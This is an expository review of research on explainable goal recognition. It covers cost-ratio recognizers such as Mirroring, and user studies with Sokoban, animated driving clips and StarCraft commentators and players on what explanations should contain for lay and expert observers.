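# Explainable goal recognition: what explanations should contain for non-expert and expert observers

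## What does a goal recognizer do, and what about it needs explaining?

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's unstated goal from a sequence of its observed actions. The agent may be a person, a robot, a ship or a character in a video game. A goal recognizer is a program that does this by assigning a probability to each goal on a list of candidates. Researchers have proposed goal recognizers for smart homes, elderly care, crime prevention and traffic monitoring. Plan recognition, a related task, also involves inferring the whole sequence of actions by which the agent intends to reach the goal.

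Explainable goal recognition is a younger branch of the field, concerned with what the program should tell a person who wants to know why it named one goal and not another, and whether the explanation should change when that person knows the domain well. The main work on it is by Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, whose 2025 paper, *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, followed a 2024 preprint of the same title. To their knowledge, their model was the first designed to explain goal recognizers.

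### The recognition problem

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses the usual formal statement of the problem, which has four inputs: a domain description, an initial state, a set of possible goals and a sequence of observations. The domain description lists the facts that can hold in the world and the actions that can change them, with each action's preconditions and effects. Some recognizers return only the goal or goals that fit best, but the ones that matter most for explanation return a probability for every candidate goal.

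Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, give a simple example. A navigation system tracks a car that may be heading for a supermarket, a gas station or a park. The domain description is in effect the street map. The observations are six moves, in which the car goes down one street, turns right onto Main Street and then passes the turn-off for the gas station.

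Whoever sets up the problem fixes the list of goals beforehand, and the definition requires the true goal to be on it. If the list is supermarket, gas station and park, the problem doesn't cover a driver going to the dentist. The probabilities of the three listed goals must still add up to one, so the program will report a most likely goal (or a tie) even if all three fit the driver's behavior badly.

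The observations can also have gaps. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, define observations as an ordered selection of steps from the actor's full plan, so steps may be missing at any point. A faulty sensor may also report steps that never happened, which Pereira and colleagues treat separately as noise.

### Recognition by planning

Older recognizers matched observations against a plan library, a stored catalogue of known ways to reach known goals, and could recognize only what was in it. In 2009 and 2010, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that computes an efficient sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. The recognizer could then generate plans as needed.

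Mirroring is a later algorithm in this family, and the one that Alshehri and colleagues use in their work on explanation. *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, by Vered, Kaminka and Biham, takes the idea from mirroring processes in the human brain, which match the actions a person sees to actions the person could carry out. The algorithm first computes the optimal plan from the start to each candidate goal, called the "ideal" plan. When a new observation arrives, it joins the actor's observed actions into a sequence and uses the planner to find the optimal continuation from there to each goal. The observed sequence and its continuation together form the optimal plan to that goal that includes the observed steps.

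Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, then score each goal g by a ratio and scale the ratios so that they sum to one:

score(g) = cost of the ideal plan to g ÷ cost of the cheapest plan to g through the observations

P(g | observations) = score(g) ÷ sum of the scores of all candidates

A score of 1 means that the actor has taken no detours on the way to g so far. Each wasted step raises the second cost and lowers the score.

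The car example illustrates this if we assume that the park is six blocks from the start by the shortest route, the gas station is ten, and every move so far lies on a shortest route to the supermarket. These distances are invented for illustration. The first two moves fit all three goals equally well. The right turn then takes the car one block away from the park, and the driver would need another block to come back, so a trip to the park through the observed streets would now be eight blocks long, and the park's score falls to 6/8.

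| Position of the car | Supermarket | Gas station | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the right turn | 1 → 0.33 | 1 → 0.33 | 1 → 0.33 |
| One block after the turn | 1 → 0.36 | 1 → 0.36 | 6/8 → 0.27 |
| Two blocks after the turn | 1 → 0.38 | 1 → 0.38 | 6/10 → 0.23 |
| One block past the gas station turn-off | 1 → 0.43 | 10/12 → 0.36 | 6/12 → 0.21 |

The same arithmetic reproduces the probabilities that Alshehri and colleagues report for an agent walking on a grid with three goals. The two leading goals each have a probability of 0.36, and the third has 0.27. One step later, the leading goals each have 0.38 and the third has 0.23.

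In the last row of the table, every move the car has made is on a shortest route to the supermarket and both rivals now require doubling back, yet the supermarket gets only 0.43. It clearly ranks first, but its number is low because a ratio of costs falls slowly. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses the same kind of ratio but passes it through an exponential function with an adjustable "temperature". With the temperature at 0.1 and all goals equally likely beforehand, the same driving on the same street map gives the supermarket 0.84 at the car's last position. So a person who reads the output as the chance that the car is going to the supermarket is partly reading a modeling choice, and neither formula ties the figure to how often such cars go there.

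Using plan cost to recognize goals relies on the assumption that agents are rational. *Plan Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Kaminka, Vered and Agmon, 2018) assumes that an agent prefers lower-cost plans for reaching its goal, so a goal gains support the closer the observed behavior comes to the lowest-cost way of reaching it. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method makes a similar assumption but compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations with the lowest-cost plan that departs from them somewhere. That comparison fails in continuous space, where even a tiny departure would count. On 450 standard problems in discrete domains, the two methods differed on only two, where Mirroring, the 2018 method, tied the true goal with two others.

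Mirroring can go wrong in ways an observer would want to know about. Since the plan has to pass through every observed step, one false sensor reading looks like a detour by the actor. Accuracy also depends on the planner. In a three-dimensional navigation test with ten candidate goals, Kaminka and colleagues found that the recognizer ranked the true goal first 35 percent of the time with a planner that guarantees near-optimal routes, and 21 percent of the time with one that does not.

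Other recognizers don't use these cost comparisons. Pereira and colleagues count landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a given goal must include, and favor the goal with the largest share already achieved. Gusmão and colleagues gave the task to large language models with no examples or special training. When the models received the actor's complete plan, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the true goal among its top-ranked candidates in 79 percent of problems and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 97 percent, compared with 99 percent for the landmark method. The prompt required each model to give its scores first and its reasons afterwards, so Gusmão and colleagues treat the reasons as an after-the-fact rationale. A recognizer can therefore produce fluent reasons that had no effect on its scores.

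### Senses of explanation

Writers on goal recognition use "explanation" for several different things, which are easy to confuse because goals themselves explain actions. For example, a driver's goal of reaching the supermarket explains why the car turned right. Every goal recognizer, in some form, finds the goal that best accounts for the behavior, which philosophers call abduction, or inference to the best explanation. In this sense, the explanation is the goal the program outputs.

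A separate line of work makes the actor's behavior easier to read. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had robot arms reach along exaggerated curves so that a person watching could tell early which object the arm was going for. Persiani and Hellström do the same for plans in general. Their planner models what the observer thinks the robot is doing and searches for the plan that would lead the observer to assign the highest probability to the true goal. Legible behavior is usually less efficient. To be legible, a driver might leave the shared street early and take a longer road that serves only the supermarket. Keren, Gal and Karpas instead redesign the environment so that different goals call for different actions sooner. These methods require control over the actor or its surroundings, which someone watching a stranger's car or a suspicious fishing boat does not have.

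Explainable goal recognition is about the remaining sense, justifying the recognizer's output to a person. This reverses the direction of the first sense, because the observed actions now explain the prediction. The recognizer's prediction of "supermarket" is explained by the car turning right and then driving past the gas station. *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues, 2025) also uses this sense of explanation.

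A justification need not describe the program's computation. "The ratio for the gas station fell to 0.83" accurately reports what Mirroring computed, but it would help almost no passengers. Alshehri and colleagues distinguish justifying a prediction from making the inference process interpretable. Their method selects observations using weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly an observation favors one goal over another. It is widely applicable because it can take the goal probabilities from any recognizer that supplies them. However, the resulting explanation can be faithful to the program's outputs while leaving out why the program produced them, for instance because a poor planner failed to find a shortcut to the park.

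### What people ask, and what counts as an answer

People may have several kinds of questions about a recognizer's output. Much of the research classifies these questions using a scheme by Lim and Dey, who studied what users want to know about systems that act on their own inferences. *What* questions concern facts, such as where the car is now and what it has just done. *Why* questions concern the reasons for an event or a prediction, and *why not* questions concern something that did not happen or that the system did not predict. *How to* questions concern the steps that could lead to a goal. *How the Experts Do It* (2017), a study of commentary on the strategy game StarCraft, uses a slightly modified list that includes *what could happen* questions, which concern what a player could have done or what will happen next.

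Research on explaining goal recognition has concentrated on "why" and "why not" questions. Alshehri and colleagues justify this focus by citing work by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, in which people most wanted these questions answered, and explaining why a system behaved as it did improved understanding and trust. According to *How the Experts Do It*, about 48 of 250 participants (19 percent) in Lim and Dey's research asked for a why explanation. This was the most popular type, but such a small share doesn't show that the other types can be ignored.

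People who ask "why A?" usually mean "why A rather than B?", though they may not mention B. An explanation that answers the second question is contrastive. Tim Miller, a co-author of the work on weight of evidence, brought this idea into AI research from philosophy and psychology. Suppose that after the car's sixth move, the passenger asks why the system predicts the supermarket. If the passenger means rather than the park, the answer is the right turn. If the passenger means rather than the gas station, the right turn doesn't answer the question, because it fitted both goals equally well. The answer is then that the car drove past the turn-off. The prediction is the same in both cases, so a program that gives one fixed explanation for it will sometimes fail to answer the passenger's question.

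The form the answer should take depends partly on psychology. Alshehri and colleagues build on social psychologist Bertram Malle's framework for how people explain everyday behavior. In this framework, people first judge whether the behavior was intentional. They explain unintentional behavior by its causes, such as ice that made a car swerve. They explain intentional behavior mostly by reasons, which consist of the actor's beliefs, desires and values. For example, a driver goes to the supermarket because they want milk, believe the supermarket has it and would rather not pay gas station prices. People expect the actor to pursue those desires efficiently, given those beliefs. Sometimes they explain where the reasons came from (the driver grew up in a house that always had milk), or how the action succeeded rather than why anyone attempted it (all the lights were green).

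The framework assumes only that people explain one another's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, not that these are its true causes. De Graaf and Malle argue that people apply the same terms to artificial agents and expect the agents to use them too, which is why a psychologist's framework is used to design a computer program. Alshehri and colleagues adopt only the part about reasons for intentional action.

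Malle's account and Mirroring both assume that an actor behaves efficiently. However, Mirroring represents costs and goals but not the driver's beliefs or values. "She believes the supermarket is still open" is an ordinary explanation of the right turn, but nothing in the cost ratios corresponds to it.

### Lay observers and domain experts

Observers, the people who receive the explanations, differ in how well they know the domain. A lay observer has no special knowledge of it beyond a short briefing. Alshehri and colleagues studied lay observers with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, whose rules fit into an instructional video. For domain experts, who have long experience of the domain, they studied shoutcasters, the professional commentators who explain StarCraft tournaments live to an audience.

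Expertise here means knowledge of the domain being observed, not knowledge of AI. A shoutcaster can infer a player's intentions from the placement of one building without knowing what a planner is, while a researcher who writes planners is a lay observer of StarCraft or fishing fleets. The distinction matters for design because designers can easily assume that "expert" users want to see more of how an AI system works. A coast guard officer with twenty years at sea knows which detours are ordinary because of weather, tides or fuel prices, but can't know without being told whether the recognizer's domain description includes any of these factors.

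## How do non-experts explain what someone is trying to do?

The most direct evidence on how non-experts explain goals comes from a study that Alshehri and colleagues ran before designing their explanation program. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse grid onto marked storage spots. Single moves are informative because the player can push a box but can't pull it. To send a box to a spot below it, the player has to stand above it, and some pushes rule out a goal for good, since a box pushed into a corner stays there.

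### The Sokoban study

Alshehri and colleagues recruited 36 adults in the United States, aged 20 to 65, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant watched an instructional video and then 18 clips, six from each of three versions of the game. The simplest version had one box to deliver and three possible destinations. Another had two boxes and four storage spots. The hardest had two boxes, six spots and a player who could push both boxes at once, which normal Sokoban doesn't allow.

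Every clip stopped before the player had finished. The median clip covered 53 percent of the player's plan, the shortest 25 percent and the longest 83 percent. The players also varied in competence. Some took the shortest route to a goal, while others took a longer one or strayed from it partway, as if they had changed their minds. A few got stuck and could not finish. Alshehri and colleagues included these failures to see how people would interpret them.

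After each clip, participants rated the likelihood of each goal from one to five, much as a goal recognizer would, and then gave reasons in their own words. The ratings served mainly to make them think about the behavior. Twelve participants, chosen at random, explained why they had rated a goal as most likely. Another twelve explained why they had not rated a goal as most likely, and the remaining twelve answered both questions.

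The participants wrote 864 explanations, half of which came from the people who answered both questions. Alshehri and colleagues removed gibberish, answers of fewer than three words and answers from people who had rushed, which left 828. To label the concepts in the explanations, four members of the team first coded a tenth of the material independently. Their raw agreement, some of which would occur by chance, was about 75 percent. Two of the four then coded the rest.

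### Contrasting one goal with another

The participants' answers differed in how much of the comparison between goals they stated. Alshehri and colleagues call an answer implicit if it gives reasons for the predicted goal and doesn't mention rival goals, explicit if it gives reasons against the rivals, and extensive if it does both. If a passenger is explaining why the car from the earlier example is probably going to the supermarket, "It's on the direct road there" is an implicit answer, and "It drove past the turn-off for the gas station" is an explicit one.

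People who had to answer both questions tended to divide their reasons between the two. They gave implicit answers to "why" and explicit answers to "why not" more often than people who answered only the corresponding question. Their answers were also shorter, averaging 20 words, compared with 23 for "why" alone and 27 for "why not" alone. Perhaps people who answer only one question include reasons they would otherwise give under the other. Fatigue could also explain the shorter answers, since people with both questions had 36 explanations to write and everyone else had 18.

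The shift comes from comparing groups of twelve, so a few participants with unusual habits could have produced much of it. The order of the questions is also unclear. Alshehri and colleagues put "why" first when describing their method, but when reporting the results they refer to "why" answers that came after "why not" answers. The order matters because people who have already considered the rival goals may answer "why" differently from people who only know that the "why not" question is coming.

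If the shift is real, the right length and content for a "why" answer depend on what else the person can ask. A program with only a "why" button might have to address rival goals in that answer, while one that also has a "why not" button could give a short case for the predicted goal and leave the rivals until the person asks about them.

### A single move as the explanation

The clips showed whole sequences of moves, but participants often based an explanation on just one move. One participant mentioned only that the player had "positioned itself on top of the box" and concluded that it was about to push the box down to goal 2. Another wrote, "Given the player's last move, box 1 belongs on goal 3."

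Alshehri and colleagues call an action used in this way an observational marker, meaning the observed action that best supports the predicted goal. A counterfactual observational marker is the observed action that is the strongest evidence against a goal the observer did not predict. Participants tended to use counterfactual markers when answering "why not" questions. One argued that "the player would have taken different steps if position 1 was the goal".

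A single move works as an explanation only if the reader knows why it matters. "It stood above the box" means little to someone who thinks the player can pull boxes. The Sokoban participants could take the rules for granted, but people bring up rules when the question calls for them. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning problems and asked why a change to each one made the best available plan worse or left no plan at all. In one problem, a rover had to collect samples and send the data to a lander. One participant said a certain path would not work because "the rover can only communicate the data when it is at location 3", which is a rule of the problem rather than something the rover did. Krarup and colleagues found that people explained differences between plans by citing details like this, whose removal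 would reduce or eliminate the difference.

The Sokoban explanations so far all look back at what the player had done. Participants looked ahead mainly when the player's moves were inefficient for every goal on the list, which left them very unsure of the goal. For example, one participant warned that box 2 could never "be put back onto a goal" if the player kept moving both boxes at once. Psychologists call this transfactual reasoning, which concerns what could happen if certain conditions hold, whereas counterfactual reasoning concerns what could have happened if the facts had been different.

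The warning about box 2 describes what the player is about to make impossible, without singling out a goal. That may be the most useful information to give about someone whose moves fit no goal. Mirroring's probabilities can't convey it. If a player's moves are equally wasteful for three goals, each goal gets 0.33, the same as if the player had not moved.

All participants saw the same 18 clips and were randomly assigned the question they answered, so the study is suited to showing how the question affects the explanation. It can't show which questions lay observers would ask on their own, because Alshehri and colleagues supplied them. Participants also wrote without time pressure and were paid $6.50, with a possible $3.50 bonus for thoughtful answers. People watching live without such a bonus would probably say less. Since participants knew all the rules and saw the whole board, the study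 provides little evidence about how lay people explain a goal when part of the scene is hidden from them or their listener.

### Explanations of driving

The Sokoban participants wrote explanations, but people may write different explanations from the ones they like to read. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied both by having one group write explanations and another rate them. They made 14 animated driving clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, and asked about a blue car's behavior. In one clip, the car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, followed by a child.

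The 54 writers each watched seven clips and responded to four prompts about each clip, one for each of four modes of explanation. The table summarizes each prompt, with examples of high-rated and low-rated answers about the car that stops for pedestrians. Ratings are out of five.

| Mode | What the writers had to do | Higher-rated answer | Lower-rated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Describe the car's actions | No ratings | No ratings |
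| Teleological (cites a purpose) | Explain why the car took these actions over different ones to reach its goal | It acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | "It just followed the directions" (2.06) |
| Mechanistic (cites what led to the action) | Explain how the car was influenced to act this way | Pedestrians were waiting, and the sharp turn required slowing (4.78) | "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" (2) |
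| Counterfactual (cites how things could have gone differently) | Describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and maybe hit someone (2.13) |

The writers produced 1,347 usable answers. A separate group of 382 people rated the 986 that were not purely descriptive. Each rater saw one clip and 13 explanations of it, and each explanation received five to seven sets of ratings. Raters judged how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and how much it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the first three ratings into a single quality score.

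Writers often mentioned purposes even when they only had to describe what happened. Of the 361 descriptive answers, 138 (38 percent) contained purposive wording, such as saying the car "waited at the crossing for pedestrians to cross". The count is rough because it came from a phrase search, and some of the phrases, such as "need to" and "have to", don't always express a purpose. Raters judged that 719 of the other 986 answers (73 percent) combined at least two modes.

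In earlier experiments with simpler systems, people preferred counterfactual explanations. Celar and Byrne showed people a program that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied when told that the person would have been under the limit after three units than when told that five units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suspected that this preference might not hold for a system complex enough for people to treat it as an agent with goals.

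In the driving study, answers to the teleological and mechanistic prompts received slightly higher quality scores than counterfactual answers (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model). The counterfactual answers were the longest on average, but the difference remained after controlling for length. The teleological and mechanistic answers scored about the same, so asking writers for a purpose worked no better than asking them what had influenced the car.

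The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the counterfactual answers. Their writers had described changes to the scene, but the raters judged them as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. The teleological prompt asked why the car took these actions "over different actions", so it invited a contrast as well as a purpose. The result is a reason not to explain a car's stop by describing changes to the scene, but it isn't evidence against contrasting one goal with another, as the Sokoban participants did.

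The main evidence for mentioning purposes comes from how raters judged the content of each answer, regardless of the prompt that produced it. The more they thought an answer referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality and the more it helped them judge when to trust the car. Among the features that Gyevnar and colleagues measured, these references to purpose were the best predictor of both outcomes, ahead of references to other road users, road layout and traffic laws. This held for mechanistic and counterfactual answers too. However, the same person rated an answer's purposive content and its quality, so raters who liked an answer may have scored it generously on everything.

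Half of the writers read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. The label had no detectable effect on how much purpose raters saw in the explanations or on the quality scores. This fits De Graaf and Malle's view that people explain machines in the same terms they use for people. The test is only partial because the rating questions always described the car as self-driving, so nobody rated an explanation of what they took to be a human driver.

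Applying these findings to goal recognition takes care, because Gyevnar and colleagues told the writers where the car was going, so the writers could use a known goal to explain its actions. The Sokoban participants instead used actions to justify a guess about the goal. A recognizer can't justify the guess "supermarket" by saying that the driver wants to go to the supermarket, but it can explain the actions it cites by their more immediate purpose. For example, "the player moved above the box to push it down" is closer to what people write, and apparently to what they like to read, than "the player moved up one square".

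The people in the driving study also knew far more about driving than a Sokoban player learns about the game from an instructional video. Of the 54 writers, 48 had a driver's license and 44 had been driving for at least two years. They were not experts in self-driving technology, but most knew from experience why a driver might slow down beside a building that blocks the view.

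## What do domain experts explain, and what do they ask?

The main evidence on how domain experts explain other people's actions comes from StarCraft II, a game in which two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies to fight each other. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, so they send out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. Professionals regularly make several hundred actions a minute. Shoutcasters, who commentate on matches and usually work in pairs, have to keep up with the play, and their audience can't ask them questions.

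*The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) combines three studies of the game. The first, already published as *How the Experts Do It*, examined the explanations that shoutcasters give. The second examined what experienced players ask when they try to understand someone else's play. The third followed two shoutcasters and a professional player as they tried to understand a real AI player. Commentators choose which questions to answer, and their choices may not match what listeners want to know, so the explanations experts give and the questions people ask need separate evidence.

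### What shoutcasters explain

The researchers randomly picked one game from each of ten matches in top professional tournaments from 2016 and 2017. Sixteen shoutcasters appeared in the ten videos, two at a time. After the researchers removed jokes and other filler, 1,024 remarks remained. They labeled each remark by the audience question it could have answered, using Lim and Dey's question types and adding a "judgment" type for remarks on how good a move was. Two people independently labeled a third of the material, with 80 percent agreement.

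| Question answered | Remarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What | 595 | "The liberators are moving forward as well" |
| What could happen | 376 | "Going to be chasing those medivacs away" |
| How to | 233 | "He should definitely try for the counter attack right away" |
| Judgment | 112 | "Very good snipe there for Neeb" |
| Why did | 27 | A player had seen enemy aircraft and so was going to build air defenses |
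| Why didn't | 6 | A worker had left some time ago, which ruled out one kind of early attack |

The counts add up to 1,349 because many remarks answered more than one question. The mix of questions was much the same for every pair of shoutcasters. Remarks answered "what" far more often than any other question, partly because "what" covers anything about the state of the game.

Only about 3 percent of the remarks explained why a player had or hadn't done something. Penney and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of time. To explain the air defenses in the table, the shoutcasters had to remember what the player's scouts had seen and connect it with what the player would do next, while the game went on. In the recordings, they often interrupt themselves and each other because something new has happened. Listeners can also miss new events while they are working through an explanation of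 earlier ones.

*How the Experts Do It* also considers the possibility that the audience didn't need to hear why. The videos were on specialist websites that casual viewers might not know about. Lim and Dey had found that people ask "why" more when a system surprises them, and well-informed viewers may have expected most of the moves.

How often a goal recognizer should give reasons depends on why shoutcasters leave them out. If shoutcasters lack time, a program that can instantly connect a prediction with earlier events should supply the missing reasons. If knowledgeable viewers don't need the reasons, the program should give them only at surprising moments. The commentary can't show which is true, because viewers couldn't ask for more explanation.

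The 3 percent figure may also be too low. Penney and colleagues had to divide continuous, overlapping talk into separate remarks, and they acknowledge that they may have split some "why" explanations. They also put some reasons for players' actions under other labels. For example, one shoutcaster praised a maneuver by the player Jjakji and added that "he knows he can't fight Neeb front on right now". Penney and colleagues use this as an example of a judgment, but it also explains the maneuver by Jjakji's belief, as in Malle's framework.

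More often, shoutcasters stated two facts and left the listener to connect them. For example, one said that a group of marines was moving on to kill the workers of a player called Xy, and then that "we need to see some units here for Xy". The first half answers "what" and the second "what could happen". Neither gives a reason, but a listener who knows the game can infer that the new units would protect the workers. Penney and colleagues call this satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer when the best one would take too much time or effort.

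Shoutcasters also saved time by using general rules. One remarked that when four enemy units are on the other side of the map, a player has to produce more zerglings (cheap fighters) and therefore fewer workers. This "how to" remark also implies why the player Iasonu wasn't making more workers. The shoutcaster could produce it quickly because it linked the current situation to a rule and didn't require recalling earlier events.

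Both shortcuts depend on the listener's knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how much a player relies on workers learns only that some units are attacking and that others may arrive. A program that imitated shoutcasters would save expert users time, but lay observers would often need the missing connection explained.

### Distance, timing and rough quantity

Shoutcasters also saved time by choosing details that suggest a strategy, such as distance. When a player was deciding where to put a new base, a shoutcaster pointed out that one of the sites was close to the opponent, "so he can harass". The site's distance from the enemy indicates how aggressive the player intends to be, while its location alone would mean little to the audience. Of the 44 remarks that combined a distance with something used for production, such as a base or a worker, 27 concerned the distance between bases or movement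 to or from a base.

Remarks about timing also let the audience infer a strategy that the shoutcaster hadn't named. In one game, a shoutcaster noted "a really quick third", meaning that the player had built a third base after only about five minutes. Bases bring in resources, and the player could have spent the same money on soldiers, so the audience could infer a plan to build up the economy first. In another game, a player was "going for very fast lurker den". A lurker den unlocks a stronger type of unit, so building one early suggested a different plan.

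Shoutcasters were often vague about quantities, as in "a lot of marines and marauders and not enough stalkers." Counting cheap units takes effort, and one more or less hardly changes an army's strength. Workers were the exception, with exact numbers in 46 remarks and vague ones in only 12. Workers matter a great deal, and the screen showed how many there were.

Counting is effortless for a program, so vague phrases aren't needed to save it work, but they can still save the listener effort. "Far more marines than stalkers" conveys the point of the comparison faster than two totals, and it also gives the listener an interpretation of the numbers.

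### Where shoutcasters look

Shoutcasters have to find information before they can explain the game, and Penney and colleagues use information foraging theory to analyze how they do it. The theory compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. People stay in a "patch", a place that contains information, while it seems to offer more than they could get elsewhere, given the effort of moving. They judge other patches from "cues", such as the label on a link or a movement at the edge of a map, and may misjudge them.

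In StarCraft, the patches include areas of the map and various tabs that the shoutcasters can open. Their favorite was the production tab, which lists what each player is building, and they kept it open almost all the time. One shoutcaster said "I would be out of a job" when the other wondered what would happen if someone taught a complete novice a few phrases and what everything on that tab meant.

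They left the production tab when they expected to learn more elsewhere. Over the ten games they opened the list of each player's current units 51 times, 30 of them because a fight seemed about to start. They also switched to a single player's view of the map 36 times, mostly to check what the scouts had found. They opened performance measures, such as income or the number of units lost, only 18 times. Thirteen of those times they were looking into past events, ten of them shortly after a fight.

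*How the Experts Do It* contrasts this with explanation systems that put performance measures first, and recommends prioritizing what an agent is doing and what it can see. The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the shoutcasters' screens always showed some basic figures, including resources and income, so they had less reason to open a tab for more. They also had to narrate the action, which a coast guard officer watching a fishing boat doesn't have to do.

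The timing is still informative, because a goal's probability, like a performance measure, sums up what has happened so far. If other experts work like shoutcasters, they may want to see the actor's current actions all the time and the probability mainly when something has just been decided, such as when a car has passed a turn-off.

### What experienced players ask

To study what domain experts ask, the researchers recruited 20 students at Oregon State University who had played StarCraft II for at least ten hours. They excluded computer science students because they wanted people who knew the game but not AI. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) first reported the study and lists each participant's experience. Participants averaged 93 hours of casual play and 47 hours of competitive play, but two had only ten hours in total and one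 had a thousand. These players are domain experts in a much looser sense than the shoutcasters.

The participants worked in pairs, so that they would talk to each other, and examined a recording of a 16-minute professional game. They could pause, rewind and inspect anything on the map. The researchers told them that one player was an AI that still had some flaws. In fact both players were human, because at the time the researchers couldn't find an AI that played well enough. The participants believed the story, and one remarked that the player "must have been programmed to spam".

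The pairs asked 202 questions out loud. The table compares them with the shoutcasters' remarks, as shares of all the labels in each set.

| Question | Asked by players | Share of players' questions | Share of shoutcasters' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 148 | 73% | 44% |
| What could happen | 16 | 8% | 28% |
| Why did | 14 | 7% | 2% |
| How to | 9 | 4% | 17% |
| Judgment | 8 | 4% | 8% |
| Why didn't | 7 | 3% | under 1% |

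Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the questions, which could easily have distorted the results, but "what" questions also make up 73 percent of those the other eight pairs asked.

Most "what" questions were requests for facts. In 43 percent of them, players wanted to identify a unit or an action ("Is that an Overseer there?"), and in 18 percent they wanted a quantity. Another 14 percent were attempts to understand a confusing scene ("What's going on over here?"). A few concerned what the players in the game could see.

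Most of the shoutcasters' "what" remarks gave basic facts, with 56 percent identifying something and 28 percent giving a quantity. Only 3 percent concerned earlier events, compared with between 10 and 17 percent of the participants' "what" questions (the published counts differ). The 2018 paper had found a close match, at about 10 percent each, but it compared the players with commentary on just two games. The study task also prompted some of the participants' questions about the past, because they had to write down when important events happened and sometimes went back for the time.

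Penney and colleagues emphasize that both groups showed little interest in "why", and the totals support this. But the two kinds of "why" question together made up 10 percent of what players asked and only about 2 percent of what shoutcasters answered. Commentary is therefore a good model for which facts an explanation should contain, but a poorer one for how often it should give reasons.

About half of the players' "why" and "why didn't" questions followed a surprise. One participant noticed a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked, "Why didn't they send the big army they had?" Two pairs asked no such questions and instead made remarks like "This is a standard build." Penney and colleagues suggest that a program could compare a player's moves with standard opening sequences and prepare an explanation whenever they differ. This would suit experts well, because they know the standard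 sequences. A lay observer has fewer expectations about the game and may find even an ordinary move puzzling.

The study probably underestimates how much people want reasons. Participants could only ask their partner, who saw the same screen and knew no more about the supposed AI's thinking than they did, so they had little cause to ask "why". Some also phrased questions as statements, remarking for example that it was "interesting" that the AI still hadn't used certain resources. People might well ask a different mix of questions if a program could answer them.

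### The cost of looking

Finding answers took the players a lot of work. Pairs spent an average of 34 minutes on the 16-minute recording, and the slowest took more than an hour. To answer the question "Is the human building any new stuff now?", one pair took seven steps, visiting building after building on the map, when a menu would have given them the answer in two clicks. The shoutcasters knew to keep that information on display, but only three of the ten pairs did.

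In the terms of foraging theory, StarCraft offers many short paths. Players watching a game can answer most questions in a few steps, but they have dozens of places to look, and the facts they have gathered quickly go out of date. Programmers hunting for an error usually have few leads at a time, but each can take many steps to follow. One StarCraft participant said, "I can't keep track of all of it!" When the researchers asked participants why they had looked at something, the reason was general monitoring in 46 percent of cases, a new event in 26 percent and a need to update old information in 21 percent.

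As a result, participants missed things they considered important. The researchers asked each pair to note the decisions that were critical to the outcome, and eight of the ten pairs included decisions to build a new base. But only one pair noted all eight of the new bases built during the game. The researchers traced nine of the misses to distractions, eight of which were fights or potential fights. Participants missed new bases even early in the game, when there were only 13 objects to watch.

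The less experienced players also noted scouting in the first few minutes, then almost stopped at around the fifth minute, when the fighting began and they turned to watching the battles. The scouts were still active, and two shoutcasters who had covered the same game continued to follow them. They made 18 remarks about scouting, most of them after the fighting began.

This limits what a program can achieve by answering questions, because people who don't notice a player's third base won't ask why the player built it. That is a reason to have a goal recognizer point out the observation that best supports its prediction before anyone asks, especially when that observation is easy to miss. The players in this study had the recording and all the time they wanted, so someone watching live would probably miss more.

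### Judging an unfamiliar player

The students thought the player was an AI, but he was a human professional, and most of what he did looked familiar to them. Experts soon had more trouble with a real AI. In 2019, DeepMind showed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. MaNa won a later exhibition match against a version that controlled the game in a more humanlike way.

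Penney and colleagues studied the live commentary on these games by the shoutcasters Artosis and Rotterdam, and recordings that Artosis and MaNa made afterwards, when they could pause and rewind. The experts had no explanations from AlphaStar, only its moves.

One puzzle was that AlphaStar seldom walled off its base. Human players in this kind of match usually block most of the entrance with buildings, and the shoutcasters described this "wall" as the agreed best way to play. When AlphaStar finally built one, MaNa was even more confused and complained, "I don't see any tendencies." There may have been none to find, because DeepMind had used five different network configurations under the name AlphaStar. MaNa was looking for a single player's habits in what were effectively several players. To predict goals from an actor's past behavior, an observer has to identify the actor correctly.

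The experts also saw that AlphaStar tended to march its army up narrow ramps, but they couldn't tell whether this was a weakness. Human players fear ramps because they can't see what is at the top, and an enemy unit can block the ramp and split the army. Artosis concluded that AlphaStar had made most of its mistakes around ramps, but had also won games by charging up them when a human would have hesitated.

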